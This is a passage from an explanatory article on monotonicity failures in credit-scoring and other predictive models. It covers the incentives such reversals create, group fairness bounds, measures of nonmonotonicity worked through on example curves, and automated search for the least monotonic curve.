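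The explanations look sensible. In one example, the model refused an applicant with a 29.4% predicted risk of default, against 1.6% for the reference applicant. A short credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries for another 31.2%. A second refused applicant had total debt about two standard deviations above the reference value, yet it contributed −0.201, so the model counted the larger debt in the applicant's favour. Total debt was not one of the six features whose direction the researchers had constrained, so this result violated no constraint, but a loan officer might struggle to explain it.

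However, Nair and colleagues produced explanations only for the monotone network. Their study shows that a monotone model can be about as accurate as an unconstrained one and still give readable reasons, but they didn't measure how much worse the unconstrained network's reasons would have been.

They also discuss using the nearest approvable point as the reference, so that applicants learn the smallest change that would get them approved. With a reversal, the advice to the woman could be to earn $200 less.

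### Rewarding people for worsening their position

That advice would work, which is itself a problem. If a lender used the unconstrained model of Taiwanese card users, which dips at five to six months late, somebody three months behind could improve their score by missing two more payments. Few people would do this deliberately, because late payments have other consequences and most borrowers don't know how their lender's model works. But a broker who files many applications might notice, or an applicant who gets two quotes with slightly different figures.

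Misreporting is easier than actually falling behind. Lenders expect applicants to exaggerate their incomes and can ask for payslips, but they have less reason to look for applicants who understate them. A model that scores an income of $3,000 above one of $3,200 rewards understatement, which lenders are less likely to catch.

Monotonicity removes the reward for getting worse, but it doesn't guarantee a reward for improving. If a borrower's score is the same anywhere from two to six months late, catching up from six months to two won't raise it.

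*Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) shows that an accurate model can create perverse incentives when people respond to it. In Penn's setup, each person decides whether to comply, which means doing whatever the classifier is trying to detect, such as keeping up with payments. Compliance has a private cost. The classifier receives only a noisy signal, which tends to be higher for people who comply, and people know in advance which signals it will reward. Penn proves that the most accurate classifier rewards either all signals above some threshold or all signals below one.

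In her worked example, the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for people who comply and 0 for those who don't. The reward is worth 5, and the cost of compliance averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | People who comply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals above −0.1 | 81% | 0.787 |
| Reward signals below −1.4 | 13% | 0.801 |

Without intermediate rounding, the second accuracy is closer to 0.798, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The second rule is more accurate because it discourages compliance. Once 87% of people don't comply, the classifier can be right most of the time by refusing nearly everybody. It rewards only about 7% of people, and Penn's figures imply that about 1.5% of those rewarded complied, so most of the few rewards go to people who didn't comply. The rule gains 1.4 points of accuracy by making the population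 behave much worse.

A lender probably wouldn't choose this rule, since nearly all the people it approved would be bad risks. The example also assumes that the designer knows how costs are distributed and that everyone understands the announced rule. It shows only that such a case is mathematically possible, and is no evidence that any real scoring model works this way. But it undermines the argument that a reversal is acceptable whenever it makes the model more accurate.

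Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, generalise the result and identify objectives that avoid it, such as requiring that a minimum share of rewarded people have complied. They also let people cheat by paying for a signal that partly imitates compliance. The best rule may then reward only a middle band of signals, because very high signals separate honest people from cheats less well, or it may reward everything outside such a band. Under the first rule, a person can miss the reward because their signal is too high.

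Penn and Patty also point out that a designer who pursues the same goal of accuracy in every group may still reward high signals in one group and low signals in another. The first group would then have a reason to comply and the second a reason not to.

### What monotonicity implies for group averages

Much research on fair models compares groups. *Statistical parity* requires groups to have the same average score or the same rate of favourable decisions. Wang and Gupta use a one-sided version, which requires the group that the model ought to favour to do at least as well on average as the other. Such comparisons now matter less under Regulation B, because the July 2026 amendments removed liability for disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a group. Husch Blackwell notes that the CFPB had not taken this position in nearly 50 years of the law. The amendments don't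 affect whether unequal averages are unfair, or whether a test for reversals would reveal them.

Suppose that a model should favour group k over group j, and that it does so for every combination x of the other features: f(x, j) ≤ f(x, k). Wang and Gupta prove that, if scores are never negative,

E[f | j] ≤ C · E[f | k],

where E[f | j] is the average score in group j. To find C, take each combination x, divide its share of group j by its share of group k, and use the largest result. (The bound requires that every combination found in group j also occurs in group k.)

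To prove the bound, we replace each person's score in group j with the score that someone in group k with the same features would get. This can't lower the average. The new average weights group k's scores by group j's mix of features. No combination of features is more than C times as common in group j as in group k, so the new average is at most C times group k's own average.

If the groups have the same mix of other features, C is 1 and the favoured group must do at least as well on average. The bound becomes much less useful when the groups differ, as in this example with a single other feature that has two bands:

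| | Score in low band | Score in high band | Share in high band | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group j | 0.2 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.74 |
| Group k | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.36 |

Group k scores higher than group j in each band, but its average is less than half of group j's because most of its members are in the low band. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the total. The high band is nine times as common in group j as in group k, so C is 9. Under the bound, group j's average is at most 9 × 0.36 = 3.24, which adds no information if scores can't exceed 1. Equivalently, group k's average is at least 0.74 / 9, or about 0.08.

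Parity does not rule out reversals either. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that selects from men and women with identical height distributions. The team takes every man above the median height and every woman below it. Half of each sex gets in, so parity holds exactly, and C is 1. Yet at any height, the team accepts everyone of one sex and rejects everyone of the other. Whichever sex the selection is supposed to favour, the reversal is as large as possible for half of all heights.

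The same thing could happen less obviously in a national funding programme. Poorer schools might get funding more often than richer ones nationally, but less often in some states. Poor schools in those states would still be at a disadvantage, even though the national average looks fine.

Wang and Gupta prove that correcting a model's reversals by replacing it with the closest monotone model, measured by total squared change in scores, can't worsen the parity violation averaged over neighbouring groups. But the middle groups cancel out of that average, leaving only the difference between the lowest and highest groups. Groups in the middle can therefore end up further apart. In one of their examples, with four levels of poverty, the gap between the two middle levels grows from 0.85 to 1.2 in the wrong direction. The correction raises scores for both levels in a band that contains 90% of the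 less poor group but only 10% of the poorer one, so the less poor group gets most of the benefit.

### The school funding experiment

Wang and Gupta also used real data to test the effect on groups. DonorsChoose.org is a website where American teachers ask donors to pay for classroom projects. The site labelled 5.91% of the 619,327 projects in the dataset "exciting", and the criteria for that label include being fully funded. The site could use a model that predicts this label to choose which projects donors see first.

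The unconstrained model with two features, poverty level and number of students reached, gave schools at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than schools at the next richer level, for both small and large projects. Wang and Gupta then constrained the score never to fall as either feature rose, and repeated the comparison with 28 features, still constraining only those two. They measured the largest one-sided parity violation between any two poverty levels, as well as violations of *equal opportunity*, which makes the same comparison using only the projects that really were exciting.

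| Features | Constraints | Test AUC | Largest parity violation | Largest equal opportunity violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.517 | 0.00704 | 0.00707 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.518 | 0.00017 | 0.00037 |
| 28 | none | 0.746 | 0.00751 | 0.00397 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.00261 | 0.00331 |

With two features, the constraints removed about 98% of the parity violation, but the model's AUC was 0.517, barely better than guessing and too low to be useful. With 28 features, a more relevant case, the constraints removed about 65% of the parity violation and 17% of the equal opportunity violation, with no loss in test AUC.

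All of these violations are under one percentage point, but they could still matter because the model may select few projects. If it selected 5.91% of them, a violation of 0.00751 would be about an eighth of the overall selection rate. Wang and Gupta give no margins of error for the violations, so it is hard to say how much the smaller differences mean.

They attribute the weaker effect with 28 features to larger differences between the groups' mixes of features. This explanation fits the bound. If the other features were independent and each had a largest ratio of 1.2 between two poverty levels, C would be 1.2 with one other feature and 1.2²⁷, or about 137, with 27. Real features overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a monotone model with many features can still leave large gaps between groups.

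### When qualification falls as the score rises

Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, study a different property with a similar name. A classifier is *within-group monotone* if, in every group, people with higher scores are at least as likely to be qualified as people with lower scores. For any two scores a < b that occur in group z,

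Pr(qualified | score a, group z) ≤ Pr(qualified | score b, group z).

Unlike monotonicity in a feature, this property concerns how outcomes change with the score, so a tester needs to know who was qualified.

A model can have either property without the other. In the earlier example of the university that gives everyone a 2.7, the accurate model has a reversal in GPA. But if all students belong to one group, its higher score still goes with the higher pass rate. Conversely, a lender's score could rise steadily with income even though people with higher scores were worse credit risks in some small group.

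The property can fail even in a *calibrated* classifier, where, for example, 40% of all the people who score 0.4 are qualified. The following numbers come from an example by Okati and colleagues, with their free parameter set to 0.2 and two groups of equal size at every score:

| Score | Qualified in group 1 | Qualified in group 2 | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
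| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 50% |

An employer that shortlists only people who score 0.5 would reject group 2 members with a 60% chance of being qualified and accept group 2 members with a 20% chance. The overall figures don't show this because the two groups' errors cancel out.

Okati and colleagues repair such a classifier with an algorithm that removes the violations by merging neighbouring scores, and always keeps as many distinct scores as possible. In this example, merging 0.4 with 0.5 gives a combined score of 0.45, at which 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are qualified. Both percentages are higher than at 0.3, so the employer can keep two distinct scores. A more obvious method, repeatedly merging the first two scores that are out of order in some group, would keep only one. It would merge 0.3 with 0.4 because of group 1, then merge all the scores because of group 2.

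A stricter alternative is to require each score to correspond to the same qualification rate in every group, so that 40% of the people who score 0.4 are qualified in each group. This would guarantee within-group monotonicity, but merging scores often can't achieve it. If the groups are equally common at every score and one always has the lower qualification rate, that group will still have the lower rate at every merged score.

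Okati and colleagues measured how often violations occur in US Census data on about 3.2 million people, with employment standing in for being qualified. With 15 distinct scores, more than 30% of non-citizens had a score at which non-citizens were more likely to be qualified than at some higher score. For people born in the US, the figure was close to zero. Averaged over all groups, the share of people affected rose from under 5% with ten or fewer distinct scores to over 12% with 40.

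Some of these reversals may be noise. The researchers used 50,000 people to calibrate the classifier and estimate the rates in each group, or about 3,300 per score when there are 15 scores. If 7% of them were not citizens, each rate for that group would be estimated from roughly 230 people and have a standard error of around three percentage points. Two neighbouring scores could then easily appear in the wrong order by chance. This would happen more often in small groups and with finer scores, which is the pattern the researchers found. An employer would have the same problem with its own applicants, and would usually have far fewer of them.

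## Ways to measure the size of a reversal

Correcting the woman's income lowered her score by 15 points, but that figure describes only one pair of inputs. A lender that wants to compare two models, or decide which fault to fix first, needs a number for a whole curve or a whole model. Several reasonable ways of calculating that number can give different answers about which model is worse.

### Four measures for one curve

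Take one applicant, hold everything except income fixed, and record the model's score at a series of rising incomes. Suppose the score is a predicted probability of repayment, so it should rise with income. Two imaginary models give these curves:

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Curve B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

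Curve A rises overall but dips at 40. Curve B is flat up to 50 and then drops.

The *largest drop* is the biggest fall in score from any income to any higher one. If fᵢ is the score at the i-th income, it is

max(0, max over i < j of (fᵢ − fⱼ)).

This gives 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 for curve A and 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08 for curve B. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) define the same quantity in *LCDB 1.1* for learning curves, which plot a model's error against the amount of training data and should fall. They compare every pair of points because an earlier analysis compared only neighbours and could miss slow declines in performance. For example, a curve with scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52 drops by only 0.02 between neighbours but by 0.08 from end to end. Comparing neighbours is enough to show whether a curve has a reversal, but not how large it is.

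The *share of violating pairs* is the fraction of all pairs of incomes whose scores are in the wrong order. Five incomes make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Curve A has one violating pair, 30 and 40. Curve B has four, because an income of 60 scores below the other four. This measure ignores the size of each violation, so researchers often also report a second number. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) gives the average size of the violations, and *Learning the irreversible progression trajectory of Alzheimer's disease* (2024) gives their total size.

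The *squared distance* is the sum of squared differences between the curve and its *isotonic regression*, the closest curve that never falls. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of distance to check whether a loan model's score rises with income.

The *rank measure* is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the Spearman correlation, the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of values. It runs from 0, when the scores are in exactly the same order as the incomes, to 1, when they are in exactly the opposite order. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, introduced it to score language models' forecasts for successive years. In curve A, the scores have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. When no scores are tied,

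ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between the rank of the i-th income and the rank of its score. Here two of the differences are 1 in size and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and the rank measure is 0.05.

### Isotonic regression by pooling

The usual way to compute an isotonic regression is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) sets out in full. It starts with each score as its own block. Whenever a block is higher than the next one, it merges the two and replaces their scores with the average. The new average may be lower than the block before it, so the algorithm also has to compare those two, as *Adaptive Monotone Shrinkage for Regression* (2015) explains. It stops when no block is higher than the next.

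For curve A, the only neighbours out of order are 0.55 and 0.45. Their average is 0.50, which lies between 0.40 and 0.60, so one merger is enough. The isotonic regression is 0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70. Two scores move by 0.05 each, so the squared distance is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

Curve B takes more steps:

1. The last two scores, 0.50 and 0.42, merge into a block at 0.46.
2. The score before them is still 0.50, so it joins the block and the average becomes 1.42/3, or about 0.473.
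3. The next 0.50 joins, which gives 1.92/4 = 0.48.
4. The first 0.50 joins, which gives 2.42/5 = 0.484.

The closest curve that never falls is therefore flat at 0.484. Four scores move by 0.016 and one moves by 0.064, so the squared distance is 4 × 0.016² + 0.064² = 0.00512.

These calculations treat all five incomes equally. The algorithm also accepts weights, so a lender could weight each income by its number of applicants. A dip at a common income would then count for more than the same dip at a rare one.

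### Which curve is worse?

| Measure | Curve A | Curve B | Worse curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 0.10 | 0.08 | A |
| Share of violating pairs | 10% | 40% | B |
| Squared distance | 0.00500 | 0.00512 | B, barely |
| Rank measure | 0.05 | 0.85 | B |

The largest drop is the most this applicant could lose by having a higher income, so it fits the woman's complaint best. The share of violating pairs is the chance that two different incomes, picked at random from the list, have scores in the wrong order. On curve A, an applicant loses only by going from exactly 30 to exactly 40, whereas on curve B anybody who reaches 60 loses.

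The squared distance shows how much the curve would have to change to become monotone. The largest drop can be read in a similar way. If its size is D, at least one of the two scores has to move by D/2 or more, and the whole curve can always be repaired without moving any score by more than D/2. Curve A needs a change of 0.05 somewhere and curve B a change of 0.04, but B has a slightly larger squared distance because all five of its scores have to move.

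The rank measure shows how closely the order of the scores follows the order of the incomes overall, but not how large any drop in the scores is. If curve A fell from 0.55 to 0.549 instead of to 0.45, its rank measure would still be 0.05 and its share of violating pairs still 10%, although hardly anyone would care about the drop.

*Measuring the lack of monotonicity in functions* (2014) examines two other measures, both of which are zero for every curve that never falls. *Quantifying non-monotonicity of functions and the lack of positivity in signed measures* (2017) defines an index as a curve's distance from the set of curves that never fall. In that paper's example, on the interval from −π/2 to π, the index is 1 for the sine curve and 2 for the cosine, which is how far each falls in total. This total is useful for a curve with many separate dips, since the largest drop may reflect only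 one of them.

For a safety test, the largest drop seems the best number to report first, with the share of violating pairs beside it. The two will often be high or low together. In the Alzheimer's study, for example, models with a larger share of violating pairs also tended to have larger gaps. But curves A and B show that this isn't always the case.

The number of incomes tested also affects the results. If curve A runs straight between its five points and the tester adds the four midpoints, the largest drop is still 0.10, but the share of violating pairs rises from 10% to 14% (5 of 36). With a real model, the extra points could also reveal dips that the first five missed.

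### From one curve to the whole model

A model has a different income curve for every combination of the other features. An applicant with few debts might have a curve that never falls, while one with many debts has a curve that drops by 0.30. The model's worst-case nonmonotonicity, measured by the largest drop, is

W(C) = max of f(x, z) − f(x, z′), over all z < z′ with (x, z) and (x, z′) both in C,

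or zero if that maximum is negative. Here z is income, x stands for the other features, and C is the set of inputs that the tester considers. Adding inputs to C can raise W(C) but never lower it, because all the old pairs are still there. "The largest reversal is 0.10" is therefore an incomplete result unless the tester also states the set. (Actually finding the maximum requires a search over curves.)

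Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat the choice of set explicitly. They measure how far a model f can get from a trusted reference model f₀:

max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x)),

where D is a measure of the difference between two outputs. The reference might be an industry-standard credit score, a simple model that experts have checked, or the version already in use. They call C the *certification set*. It should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, including very unlikely ones, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

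Although this framework isn't specifically about monotonicity, a limit on deviation from a monotone reference also limits the size of a reversal. Suppose the model's score is always within 0.04 of such a reference on C. At the lower income, the model can be at most 0.04 above the reference, and at the higher income at most 0.04 below it, so no reversal between two inputs in C can exceed 0.08. The converse doesn't hold, since a model can be far from the reference and still be monotone. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that, for safety in general, a large deviation is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a risk, because the new model may have found a useful pattern that the reference lacks.

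For data with many features, they suggest building the set from real cases, so that it contains every input within a distance r of some case in a dataset. In their experiments, they measure r in standard deviations for features such as income. At r = 0 the set contains only the test cases, and as r grows it eventually covers every combination of values.

One experiment used US mortgage applications from 2018. The reference was a decision tree with eight leaves, and the new model was a GAM. Wei and colleagues looked for the applicant whose predicted chance of approval fell furthest below the tree's prediction:

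| r | Debt-to-income ratio | Loan as a share of property value | Property value | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 95% | $415,000 | $77,000 |
| 0.1 | about 46% | 100–101% | $120,000 | at most $28,500 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 100–101% | $120,000 | at most $28,500 |

Even a small radius produced a very different worst case, in which a much poorer applicant wanted to borrow the full value of a cheaper home. An expert might well prefer the new model here, because the tree gave everyone in that leaf the same 65% chance of approval, while the GAM scored the weaker applications lower.

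The set can also determine whether a tester finds a fault. In an experiment on predicting high incomes, a GAM gave an oddly low score to people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. This may be an artefact, since people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. In the leaf of the reference tree where the two models usually differed most, the worst case had a capital loss of $78 or less for every r up to 0.6. It moved into the suspicious interval only at r = 0.8, so a tester who stopped at 0.6 would have had no reason to look there.

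A large set of inputs may contain impossible people. The appendix to *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a female husband in a dataset that defines husbands as male. A card user who is six months behind in September but was only one month behind in August is also impossible. If the largest drop occurs only for someone who can't exist, it exaggerates the risk to applicants. But excluding inputs merely because they are rare would be a mistake, since unusual people can still apply.

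Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, measured the same models over three sets. They studied neural networks that several data owners train together without sharing their records. For each set, they calculated the share of inputs at which the score had a slope in the wrong direction for at least one feature. These are the averages for networks trained without constraints:

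| Prediction task | Test cases | All combinations within the 1st–99th percentiles | All combinations within the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 5% | 15% | 26% |
| Good credit (German data) | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Heart disease | 49% | 44% | 50% |

The income model looks five times worse over the full range of inputs than on the test cases. Much of that range doesn't resemble any real person. For example, it combines huge capital gains with every possible value of the other inputs. The choice between the full range and the test cases made little difference for the heart disease model. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for the income model over the full range.

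When the set grows, the share of inputs with a wrong slope can fall, as it does in the second column for heart disease, but the largest reversal can only stay the same or increase. Random sampling is also much better at estimating the share than at finding the largest reversal. Alif and Afrin show that if 2,000 random inputs contain no wrong slope, we can be 95% confident that wrong slopes occupy at most 0.15% of the set. The sample doesn't limit how large a reversal in that 0.15% could be.

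Comparing random pairs of people from the data is a poor way to estimate the share of violating pairs for a whole model. These people differ in every feature, so comparing their scores tests the strong version of monotonicity, which few lenders would want. On the income data, Alif and Afrin found the same violation rate, 29%, for an unconstrained network and for a network whose design makes reversals impossible.

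### Choices that change the number

Two testers can use the same model, measure and test set and still report different sizes for a reversal. One reason is that they may use different scales for the score. Many models calculate log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert them to a probability p. If a higher income raises one applicant's predicted probability of default from 1% to 4%, and another's from 45% to 55%, the second reversal is larger in probability (10 percentage points against 3), but the first is larger in log-odds (about 1.42 against 0.40).

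| Reversal | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 45% to 55% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The second reversal is larger in probability, but the first is larger in log-odds. Probability is likely the better scale for a lender that worries about losses, because the expected loss on a loan is proportional to the probability of default. Log-odds are better for spotting large relative changes among safe borrowers, whose risk quadruples in this example. The share of violating pairs and the rank measure are the same on both scales, because converting between them never changes the order of two scores.

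A feature's units affect any measure that involves a slope or an area, but not the largest drop. Curve A falls by 0.01 per thousand dollars between 30 and 40, or by 0.00001 per dollar. Inouye and colleagues add up the distance to the monotone curve over an interval of the feature, so their result would be a thousand times larger with income in dollars than in thousands of dollars. Dividing by the length of the interval would remove this dependence on units. To compare different features, Alif and Afrin give slopes per standard deviation.

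Tied scores cause more trouble, because monotonicity allows them but some measures penalise them. The four equal scores in curve B share the average of ranks 2 to 5, which is 3.5, and the score of 0.42 has rank 1. The correlation of these ranks with the incomes is −0.71, which gives the 0.85 in the earlier table. The shortcut formula with squared rank differences is valid only without ties, and would give 0.625 here. If the last score were 0.58 instead of 0.42, the curve would never fall, yet its rank measure would be 0.15. For a completely flat curve, ρ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A tester who uses the rank measure should therefore check separately whether the curve ever falls.

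TheKÿ share of violating pairs can also depend on how ties are counted. Six of the ten pairs in curve B are tied, and leaving them out of the total would change the share from 4 of 10 to 4 of 4, or 100%. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses (1 − τ)/2 as the fraction of reversed pairs. This gives the correct fraction for curve A, where τ is 0.8 and the result is 0.1. For curve B, τ is −0.4 and the result is 0.7 instead of 0.4, because the formula counts each tied pair as half a violation.

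Most testers also need a tolerance, a size below which they ignore a reversal. When scores vary between measurements, they can use a statistical test to set it. Yan and colleagues find the pair with the largest violation and test whether the violation is significant over repeated training runs. Because they pick the worst of many pairs, they divide the significance level by the number of pairs. Five points form ten pairs, so a level of 0.05 becomes 0.005. A lender could use the same method to check whether a dip persists when it retrains its model.

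A finished credit model normally returns the same score for the same form, so even its tiny reversals are real. The tolerance therefore has to reflect a judgement about how large a drop matters. In the German credit data, Alif and Afrin found wrong slopes at 7% of inputs with a tolerance close to zero, but at only 0.35% when they ignored slopes below 0.1 log-odds per standard deviation. Fluri and colleagues call a violation "strong" if it exceeds 0.2. For five forecasts without ties, the rank measure is Σdᵢ²/40, so swapping two neighbours gives 0.05 and never counts as strong, no matter how far apart the two forecasts are.

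Finally, whether a drop changes the decision depends on the cut-off. Under curve A with a cut-off of 0.50, the applicant gets a loan at an income of 30 but not at 40. With a cut-off of 0.60, the applicant is refused at both incomes. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the decision for any cut-off above 0.45 and up to 0.55. The size of the drop is therefore the width of the range of cut-offs at which the applicant would get the loan at the lower income but not at the higher one.

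Some models return only a decision, such as whether to grant bail, so a tester can see only whether the decision changes. Where scores are available, Wei and colleagues prefer to compare them, because scores also show the size of the change. A lender should probably record both the size of each drop and whether it crosses the current cut-off. The woman's fall from 640 to 625 crossed the cut-off of 630. If she had fallen from 790 to 775, she would still have got the loan, though perhaps at a higher interest rate. If the lender lowered its cut-off to 600, she would get the loan at either income, but the lender, using the same model, might then refuse somebody else for earning more.

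## Finding the least monotonic curve of a model

A lender with 1,000 applicants and seven numeric features has 7,000 curves to check, one for each applicant and feature, which is too many for people to look at. Testers often plot an average instead, but averaging can hide the curves they are looking for. Inouye and colleagues developed a method called Automated Dependence Plots, which uses a program to search for the least monotonic curve, so that people only have to look at that one.

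### Average curves and individual curves

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average score changes with one feature. To draw one for income, the tester sets every applicant's income to $20,000, leaves their other features alone and averages the scores, then does the same at $30,000 and so on. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot skips the averaging and draws one curve per applicant. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) and pointed out that the partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.

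Suppose a model predicts the probability of repayment for two applicants:

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Second applicant | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The average rises at every step, so the partial dependence plot shows no reversal, but the second applicant's score falls by 0.32 when they earn more. A reversal is even easier to miss when it affects few people. If the score rises by 0.05 for 90% of applicants and falls by 0.30 for the rest, the average still rises by 0.015.

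A falling average, however, does prove that there is a fault, because at least one applicant's curve must drop by at least as much as the average does.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data:

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise,

where 1(X₃ ≥ 0) is one if X₃ is at least zero and zero otherwise. X₂ therefore raises the outcome by 5 per unit in one half of the cases and lowers it by 5 per unit in the other half. They trained boosted trees on 1,000 such cases. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat, which suggests that X₂ hardly matters, while the ICE curves split into a rising bundle and a falling one.

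They found a milder version in real data on Boston house prices. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the median home value in each neighbourhood. Its average prediction barely changed with the age of the homes, but its predictions generally rose with age in neighbourhoods where homes had many rooms and fell with age elsewhere. This disagreement between the curves isn't a fault in itself, because the pattern could well be true of Boston and nobody had specified which way the prediction should move.

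Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve, which helps find reversals. A curve that rises by 0.2 and then falls by 0.1 still ends above its starting point, but its slope turns negative where the fall begins.

Individual reversals can be very common. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes a test of a bladder cancer recurrence model in which researchers worsened one feature at a time for each patient. Worsening carcinoma in situ, a flat, high-grade type of tumour, lowered the predicted risk in 90.2% of comparisons. Raising the number of tumours lowered it in 19.7%, by as much as 11.9 percentage points, even though the patients' records showed the expected trend for that feature. An average curve would probably have revealed the problem with carcinoma in situ but could easily have hidden the one with the number of tumours, since the risk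 rose or stayed level in the other 80% of those comparisons.

*Effector* (2024) describes a software package that offers a compromise between one average curve and thousands of separate ones. It scores how much the separate curves differ from their average and, where the score is high, splits the cases into regions with one average curve each. This would separate the two applicants above if a recorded feature, such as having a mortgage, explained why their curves differ. A region's average could still hide the curves of a few unusual people.

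Another common tool, LIME, approximates the model around one applicant with a straight-line formula. A straight line has only one slope, so it can't show a dip. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) considers using LIME to detect conflicts with an expected direction, but lists ICE curves among the more direct methods. In a loan model example from Inouye and colleagues, a similar local line may be adequate for loan durations above 46 months but far off for shorter ones.

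### How the search works

The search needs ways to draw a curve, score it, and find the curve with the highest score.

To draw a curve, the program starts from a real applicant x₀ and moves in a direction v, which lists how fast each feature changes:

g(t) = f(x₀ + t · v), for t between a and b.

If only one entry of v differs from zero, the curve is an ICE curve. If v is 0.6 for the loan amount and 0.8 for age, both measured in standard deviations, the two features change together at those rates. Inouye and colleagues limit the number of features that may change, usually to three or fewer, so that people can read the plot.

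The score, which they call the *utility* of the plot, is the distance from the curve to the closest monotone curve:

U(g) = min over h in H of ∫ L(g(t), h(t)) dt.

H is the set of monotone curves, and L measures the gap between two values, for example by squaring their difference. Isotonic regression finds the h in H that best fits the model's curve. The utility is zero if the model's curve is monotone and grows with its distance from the nearest monotone curve. The program also draws h as a dotted line to show where the model departs from it and by how much.

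Finally, the program looks for

max over x₀ and v of U(g).

This gives every curve the benefit of its best monotone fit, then picks the curve for which even the best fit is poor.

Finding this maximum is hard because the model may be a black box, and the score of a tree-based model moves in jumps, so the program can't follow slopes towards a worse curve. It has to try directions and compare the results. Inouye and colleagues do this with an algorithm they call *greedy coordinate pairs*:

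1. Try each feature alone and keep the one with the highest utility.
2. For each pair of features, rotate the current direction in the plane of that pair through a set of evenly spaced angles. Skip any direction that changes too many features.
3. Move to the best direction found.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rotation raises the utility.

With seven features, 20 angles and a limit of three features, the first step needs seven curves. Adding a second feature takes 6 × 20 = 120 more. The next round takes 11 × 20 = 220, because rotating two features that aren't changing does nothing and only 11 pairs contain at least one of the two chosen features. The program reaches three features after about 350 curves and needs some more to confirm that it can stop. Trying every set of three features at the same resolution would take 35 × 20 × 20 = 14,000. If each curve has 100 points, 350 curves from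 each of 100 applicants means 3.5 million queries, which is manageable on the tester's own computer but could be impossible through a lender's website.

The drawback of this saving is that the algorithm never goes back to compare directions that looked poor early on. It may therefore stop at a direction that no single rotation improves, even though a very different direction would give a less monotonic curve.

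### Keeping the curves near real applicants

Partial dependence plots can ask a model about implausible combinations of features, as *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) notes, and so can a search that moves an applicant a long way along a line. To keep a curve realistic, Inouye and colleagues can fit a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the data and end the curve where the density becomes too low. If the data have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Gaussian density at x depends only on

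D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which is a squared distance from the average applicant that allows for correlation between features. A lower limit on density is therefore an upper limit on D². Along a straight line D² is a quadratic function of t, so the end points a and b are the two solutions of a quadratic equation.

The limit on D² excludes very unlikely customers, such as the card user who is six months behind in September but was only one month behind in August. Suppose the two lateness figures have a correlation of 0.95. Somebody two standard deviations above average in both months has a D² of about 4.1, while somebody two standard deviations above average in September and average in August has a D² of about 41. Any limit between those values keeps the first customer and excludes the second.

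The fit will be rough, because lateness and loan amounts don't follow a bell curve. Inouye and colleagues also give reasons to leave the realistic region on purpose, such as checking how a model treats rare or adversarial inputs.

### Does the search find the worst direction?

Inouye and colleagues tested the algorithm on a random forest trained on German loan applications. It found a curve with a utility of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random directions, each changing at most three features, reached 0.0007. If these are average squared distances on a probability scale, the algorithm's curve typically differs from the closest monotone curve by about 0.04, and the best random one by about 0.026. The algorithm clearly beat random guessing, but this comparison doesn't show how close 0.0016 is to the true maximum.

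The researchers tested the algorithm on random models whose worst direction they knew in advance. They built these models from polynomials that were clearly nonmonotone in certain directions and nearly monotone in the others. The algorithm found the correct direction in 100% of cases when one feature could change, 97% with two and 98% with three. They attribute the failures to models whose worst direction was hard to identify, for example because the curve there was almost constant.

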